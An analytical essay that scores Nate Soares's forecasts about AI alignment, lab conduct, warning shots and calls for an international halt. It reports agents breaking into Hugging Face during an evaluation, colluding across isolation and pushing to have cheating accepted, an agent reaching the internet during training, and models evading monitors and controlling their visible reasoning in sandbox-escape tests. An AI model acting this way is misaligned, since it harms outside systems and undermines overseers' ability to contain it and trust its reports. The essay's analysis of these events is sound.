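Soares said in advance that better results on alignment tests before the turn would not change his mind. He expected such results and thought they would give people a false sense of security. A technical understanding of intelligence might persuade him he was wrong, and so might AI reaching certain levels of ability without a turn, but he could say only that he would hopefully recognize those levels. The prediction is not yet due. He didn't name the levels, which is a serious weakness because skeptics can't tell which successes should count against the prediction.

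In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the illustration. He argues that humans leapt ahead because culture eased an unusual bottleneck. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, but human culture passes some of it on. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope says AI developers have no comparable untapped source of learning, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

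*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison, since the mechanism is never quite the same. That is true, but it's a weak defense of the comparison with evolution, which Soares had called the one real example of intelligence being developed. *Sharp Left Turn*, another LessWrong post, gives a better reply by reading Soares as describing a mechanism and not just pointing to a precedent. The argument about shared lessons and unguided goals doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

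Pope also accepted that AI might advance very quickly once it contributed more to AI research than people did. He expected existing alignment methods to keep working through that acceleration, which is the clearest difference between his predictions and Soares's. AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' research, so these predictions may soon be tested.

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, made a different criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that MIRI had treated specifying human values in a form a machine could use as a major difficulty in its older work. Because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already judge everyday moral questions sensibly, he thought MIRI should admit that this part had proved easier than expected. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted an advanced AI could predict human judgments.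 He thought the hard part was getting it to care about them. Soares had made a similar point in 2022, writing that good answers to moral questions were not much evidence either way.

Barnett has a point about Soares's earlier statements. In the October 2016 fundraising post, Soares wrote that AI would have to rely on imperfect stand-ins for human values unless people made an "enormous, multi-generational" effort to teach it every detail. Within a few years, language models learned much of that detail from ordinary text. Soares's claim has proved wrong if "teach" meant giving the machine the knowledge, but is still open if it meant making the machine act on that knowledge.

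### Long tasks and wanting things

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (24 November 2023), Soares argued that language models' lack of desires and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. He was answering people who said that the models didn't seem to want anything, and that those who had warned of goal-driven AI should reconsider. In his sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering toward it whatever obstacles appear. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Soares reasoned that long projects constantly run into obstacles, so an AI that finishes them must want things in this sense. He added that what it wants need not be what its makers trained it to want.

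In the comments on the post, Christiano objected that Soares had shifted between two meanings of "want." In the first, a model may be equally good at working out how to achieve X or Y, so the user controls what it "wants" by changing the request. In the second, which the usual arguments for AI risk depend on, people can't control or test the system's goals. Defenders of Soares's argument answered that the world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan everything in advance, so a system that succeeds must keep correcting its own course.

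Another commenter offered a forecast to test the claim. He gave a 70 percent chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred to a random one from an American bookstore at least half the time, and he expected this to be possible without general goal-directedness. Even a clear result would have settled little because, as a further commenter noted, people disagreed about what it means for an AI to remain a mere tool, and nobody knew how to measure that.

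Soares's main claim is too vague to score. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but this doesn't test the claim, because by his definition any system that overcomes obstacles to finish a task already wants something. He admitted that the point seemed "almost tautological" to him. His addition about unintended goals is more substantive. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a July 2026 evaluation fit it well, but one incident doesn't show that unintended goals are typical.

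### The central claim of the 2025 book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky draw on these ideas to predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In 2021 Soares had given about a 10 percent chance that advanced AI arriving by 2070 would not end in catastrophe. The book's wording allows no such chance, but its prediction covers only superintelligence built with current methods.

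The prediction can't be settled until superintelligence exists, but evidence could weaken it before then. Researchers might learn to read a system's goals reliably, or show that goals instilled in a weak system survive large increases in ability, even when the system has a real opportunity to escape. Soares and Yudkowsky would probably not accept the second kind of result as decisive. They argue in the book that methods tested on AI too weak to take over must work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. This worry is reasonable, but it lets them discount almost any success with today's models.

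Expert reviewers disagreed about the quality of the book's argument. The philosopher William MacAskill found the book disappointing in a short online review in September 2025. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI progress, and treated any misalignment as if it were catastrophic. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and used to work at MIRI, was much more positive in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He considered the first two parts the best available introduction to the risk for general readers, but he too was unpersuaded by the central thesis and thought the book left out crucial counterarguments.

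### Evidence from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. These findings support Soares's fear that methods of control will weaken as AI improves. But the models were following instructions, so the tests show what they can do, not that they have goals of their own.

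Other results favor Carlsmith, who had expected AI to help with alignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is real progress, and it came from the kind of help that Soares had thought would matter little. But it is only weak evidence against the sharp left turn, because Soares had predicted that AI would improve on measures of alignment first, and results from small models can't establish how a far more capable one would behave.

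Christiano has meanwhile become very worried about the near future. *"Sock puppets"* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", that is, by November 2029. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

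In 2016 Soares had named Christiano as someone who disagreed with him about the difficulty of alignment. They disagreed about how hard it is without a principled theory of how AI reasons, and Christiano's three-year warning doesn't show that he has come to agree with Soares on that. He could still think alignment is manageable with enough time. The warning suggests he doubts that people will have enough time, which is close to what Soares told Carlsmith in 2021.

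## How AI companies and governments would behave

The time available for alignment work depends largely on what AI companies and governments do. Soares made forecasts about both, beginning with a favorable one about OpenAI.

### OpenAI's launch

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a $1 billion research nonprofit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Soares had been talking to Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, and welcomed OpenAI in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015). He wrote that he was "optimistic" that it would lead to promising new work on alignment, as well as research on making AI more capable.

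In November 2021 he struck out that sentence and added a note saying that, as he remembered it, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015 and had written only from the optimism. He also worried that readers might think he was hoping for capabilities research. He had meant that OpenAI would mainly do capabilities research, and that he hoped it would also do a good amount of alignment research.

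Soares's original claim, in 2015, required only that OpenAI produce some interesting alignment research, and it held. OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers and became a standard way to shape chatbots' behavior. Soares may not find that work promising, since he told Carlsmith in 2021 that alignment research "hasn't been going very well so far".

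His correction doesn't change the verdict. A track record consists of what a forecaster published at the time, because doubts added later could excuse almost any wrong prediction. Soares wrote the note from memory six years later, when OpenAI had become a leading developer of powerful AI and pessimism about it looked wiser. He deserves credit for leaving the old sentence visible. The note is most useful for interpreting his other statements from that period. It shows that he left out his doubts about a lab he hoped to work with, so his kind words about companies while he ran MIRI are weak evidence of what he expected from them.

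### The "Catch 22" forecast

Soares was much less diplomatic by 2021. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he predicted that the last stage before superintelligence would be "more like a WWII story from Catch 22" than one from *Saving Private Ryan*. He meant that people would fumble rather than dutifully carry out a clear purpose.

Soares gave several examples. In one, an AI draws up plans to kill all humans, and its developers retrain it until the plans stop appearing, despite warnings that this hides the problem without fixing it. In another, worried employees have too little influence to stop their colleagues from building a dangerous system. In a third, a team deploys an unsafe AI because a government already has a copy and is using it even more recklessly. He thought it quite plausible that someone would do something as crazy as running AGI without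 restrictions on computers connected to the internet.

Carlsmith found the last two examples "pretty imaginable" but doubted the first, because he thought a lab head who saw an AI planning to kill everyone would do a lot more than retrain it. He also argued that incompetence can make people too cautious. People are suspicious of nuclear power and cloning, for instance, and react strongly to small accidents with self-driving cars.

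A July 2026 incident at OpenAI allows a first comparison with Soares's predictions. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research learned about the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also spent days trying to get the evaluation to accept cheating.

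OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its work for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required a pause.

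A research model gained limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that an agent had reached a public chatbot service during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The main change that followed was that OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) described further safeguards, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

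Soares's internet example comes closest to what happened. OpenAI did restrict its models, but the restrictions failed, and it removed live internet access from frontier training only after a second incident.

His retraining example fits less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model trained for long tasks, which the company had missed in its tests before deployment. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used the failures to design new tests and improve its alignment methods. Soares could reasonably ask whether this removed the bad behavior or only its visible signs, and passing the new tests would not settle the question. Still, OpenAI tried to find out what its tests had missed, which the developers in his example did not do. Outsiders can't easily tell whether worried employees lost arguments within the company.

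The forecast can't be settled yet, because it describes the final stage before superintelligence and how people who have AGI would behave. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI lost control of its agents more than once, as Soares would have expected, but it also stopped valuable work twice, which his examples suggest would be unlikely.

### Warning shots

In 2021, Soares made two predictions about AI failures that don't kill everyone. First, he thought failures costing a trillion dollars or more would be rare, because few AI systems would be capable of that much damage but not of killing everyone. AI might progress past that range "in a weekend". Second, if people were lucky enough to get a warning shot (a serious, visible failure that leaves them able to respond), he expected civilization to "squander it completely". He thought it probably wouldn't even slow AI research noticeably, because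 businesses would have too much money at stake and people could always blame the mistake on the system being too stupid.

Carlsmith offered Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples. Both accidents did far less harm than COVID-19, Soares's main example of a wasted warning, but they provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. Carlsmith also imagined a rogue AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before humans regained control, perhaps by turning off the entire internet. He could easily see this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed such a disaster might be enough to provoke that response, but he predicted it wouldn't happen because too narrow a range of abilities would let an AI do so much damage and still be stopped.

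Soares's two predictions are hard to test together. He thinks a warning shot big enough to change minds is very unlikely, and he can say that a smaller one was never a fair test.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (6 October 2022), Soares said he had been advising people since early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He said they had achieved approximately nothing despite "valiant effort". He had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers would have more influence once they were older and more senior, but said anyone relying on this had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

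Some commenters on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One listed threats that governments had acted on, including the Y2K bug, dangerous asteroids and the September 11 attacks. Another suggested that a warning shot might lead the top AI labs to focus more on safety or slow their releases, even if no government changed its policy.

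That last suggestion describes 2026 fairly well. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and paused some of its work. In September its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Within days Anthropic offered to collaborate, though it criticized OpenAI's suggested measure of ability.

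Governments did less. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit could eventually change how labs behave, but it is only three weeks old. The race continues, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, although Altman had acknowledged "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's unreleased models.

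Some people explained the incident away, as Soares had expected, though they didn't use the excuse he predicted. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents hadn't really been hacking or cheating, and that OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. Marcus (2026) attacked a viral post that described the agents as secret civilizations in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. He quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who disliked the post's language but still thought the incident showed that evaluations and containment needed massive improvement. These disagreements over how to interpret the incident support a remark by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

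Events this small can count against Soares's claim but can't do much to support it, since a world that ignored the break-in might still respond to a trillion-dollar disaster. If a fairly cheap incident can get a leading company to halt its most important work, even briefly, it is harder to believe that a vastly more expensive one would have no effect. The claim can't yet be judged for disasters of the size that Soares and Carlsmith were discussing, but "squander it completely" already looks too strong. His other prediction, that trillion-dollar failures "just don't happen all that often", is too vague to score. There hasn't been one yet, and he could still say he was right after one or two.

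### Gain-of-function research

Soares's main evidence about warning shots was itself a forecast. In 2021 he asked whether the world would "conclusively" stop gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, after COVID-19. He also asked whether anyone would build and maintain the systems to develop and deploy vaccines quickly. He predicted "lol no. Not even close."

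He thought this was an easy case compared with AI, because the research had large risks and dubious benefits, and only a handful of academics wanted it. If governments couldn't ban it, he saw no reason to expect them to restrain an industry with enormous profits to defend. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling".

In his October 2022 post, Soares wrote that governments were nowhere near a global ban and that the United States was still funding the research. One commenter added that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, but another thought smaller sums had survived.

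American policy has since moved toward restriction. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern such as China and Iran. It also suspended federal funding for such research elsewhere until officials had written a new oversight policy. The order did not ban privately funded research and could not stop other governments from funding it. The pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted the same month does not ban the research either. In August 2025 the US health department canceled 22 vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

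Soares's bet has held, since no worldwide ban exists. "Not even close" was more accurate in 2022 than it is now, because a major funder has suspended its support. The suspension took more than five years, so a warning can apparently still influence policy long after people have given up on it. That is somewhat reassuring for biology, but Soares doubts there will be that much time with AI.

### The 2023 posts on AI labs

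In the spring of 2023, Soares praised DeepMind in a short post, *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*. He thought the company had promoted itself heavily from about 2013 to 2016 and had since deliberately avoided making AGI research look exciting. Commenters were less sure. One pointed to Gato and AlphaCode, DeepMind systems that had attracted a lot of attention. Another thought DeepMind had said little about AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, because the program had only partly succeeded.

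In his post, Soares guessed at DeepMind's motives but did not predict that it would stay quiet, so there is no forecast to score. Google DeepMind did not stay quiet, and by November 2026 it had released four models in seven weeks.

That October, just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Soares reviewed six companies' safety policies in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). He ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, then DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Judging whether the policies were good enough to protect the world, he gave all six an F, though he said some got "a much higher F grade than others". *AI Safety Policies*, from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, scored only how well the policies met the government's requests, and gave Anthropic 82 percent and DeepMind 75 percent.

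The review contains a few forecasts, most of them too vague to score. Soares wrote that AI would at some point become so capable that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would effectively guarantee human extinction. He said this might happen in a few decades or in the next year. He also thought it "pretty likely" that anyone paying careful attention would eventually realize that modern AI methods can't safely produce superintelligence, but "eventually" and "paying careful attention" are too vague to test. His colleague Matthew Gray made the review's sharpest comment on a forecast, calling OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment of superintelligence in four years "wildly unrealistic", so it doesn't count as a prediction by Soares.

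Soares doubted that labs would find easy fixes, as some people hoped, when their tests showed that they couldn't safely continue. He wrote "that's not my guess at what will happen" and asked what the plan was if smaller groups were close behind. In August 2026, OpenAI reached a danger level at which it had promised to pause. It paused for two weeks, then resumed with new monitoring that added 20 percent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy that had required the pause.

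This could mean the problems were easy to fix, or that OpenAI went ahead without fixing them. The second incident, in September, makes the optimistic explanation less convincing. But the August finding was about hacking ability, and OpenAI never said it had reached a point where it could not proceed safely. It is too early to judge whether Soares's claim is right.

### From building aligned AI to halting AI

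In his 2015 forum session, Soares said he could see only two ways for humanity to stay safe. One was to build an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from improving themselves out of control. The other was extensive global coordination, either to develop AI slowly and carefully or to reach brain emulation first. He considered aligned AGI "slightly more promising", but he strongly supported work on coordination and called it the most neglected part of reducing risks to humanity's survival.

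He had reversed that order by October 2023. In his review of the company policies, he called for "an indefinite pause on progress toward AGI" and saw only "some faint hope" that alignment could become tractable in the coming decades. He wanted governments to monitor chips and indefinitely stop the development of better ones. He also proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate the danger from each lab. In theory, the lab could then pay the people of the world an insurance premium for putting them at risk.

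In 2021, Soares described civilization as "categorically incapable" of coordinating to give researchers more time. He later came to support seeking a political solution because MIRI's main research program had failed by 2020, he saw little progress elsewhere, and in 2023 the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI's leaders still thought a political solution was very unlikely, but they considered every other plan worse.

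The 2015 comparison is too vague to score, since no event could show that one path was slightly more promising than the other. Soares later changed his mind, which counts against the comparison but doesn't prove it wrong. His 2021 remark about coordination is more definite. A working international halt, which he now spends much of his time trying to bring about, would refute it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky propose that countries agree to put all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI where international observers can monitor it. They suggest a very low limit, under which nobody could own more than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods would also become illegal. Countries would have to be willing to enforce the agreement with military force,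 including by bombing a data center if a government refused to shut it down.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), Soares urged people who work on AI policy to state their fears openly. He discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. Legislators weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the drafters had been too timid, because nobody who believed that everyone might die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations.

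He had some newer evidence from early readers of the book. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and a sixth gave it qualified support. This is encouraging for his argument, but people who agree to endorse a book are a poor guide to how legislators will vote. He wrote that members of Congress had praised it in private, but none would yet do so publicly.

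In the same post, Soares wrote that if the book's supporters did their job well, there was "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and ordinary people would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of 2025. The book became a bestseller. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has warned about AI's risks for years, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced an interview with Soares by saying that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world". What Soares hoped for had mostly not happened by the deadline, but his forecast is too vague to score because "a real chance" could mean 10 percent.

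Governments have mainly asked companies to explain how they manage risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies and refers to California's SB 53, a successor to the vetoed bill, and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In response to these rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from the models that the California and European laws cover. Companies can follow both laws and still try to build superintelligence, which Soares wants governments to prohibit.
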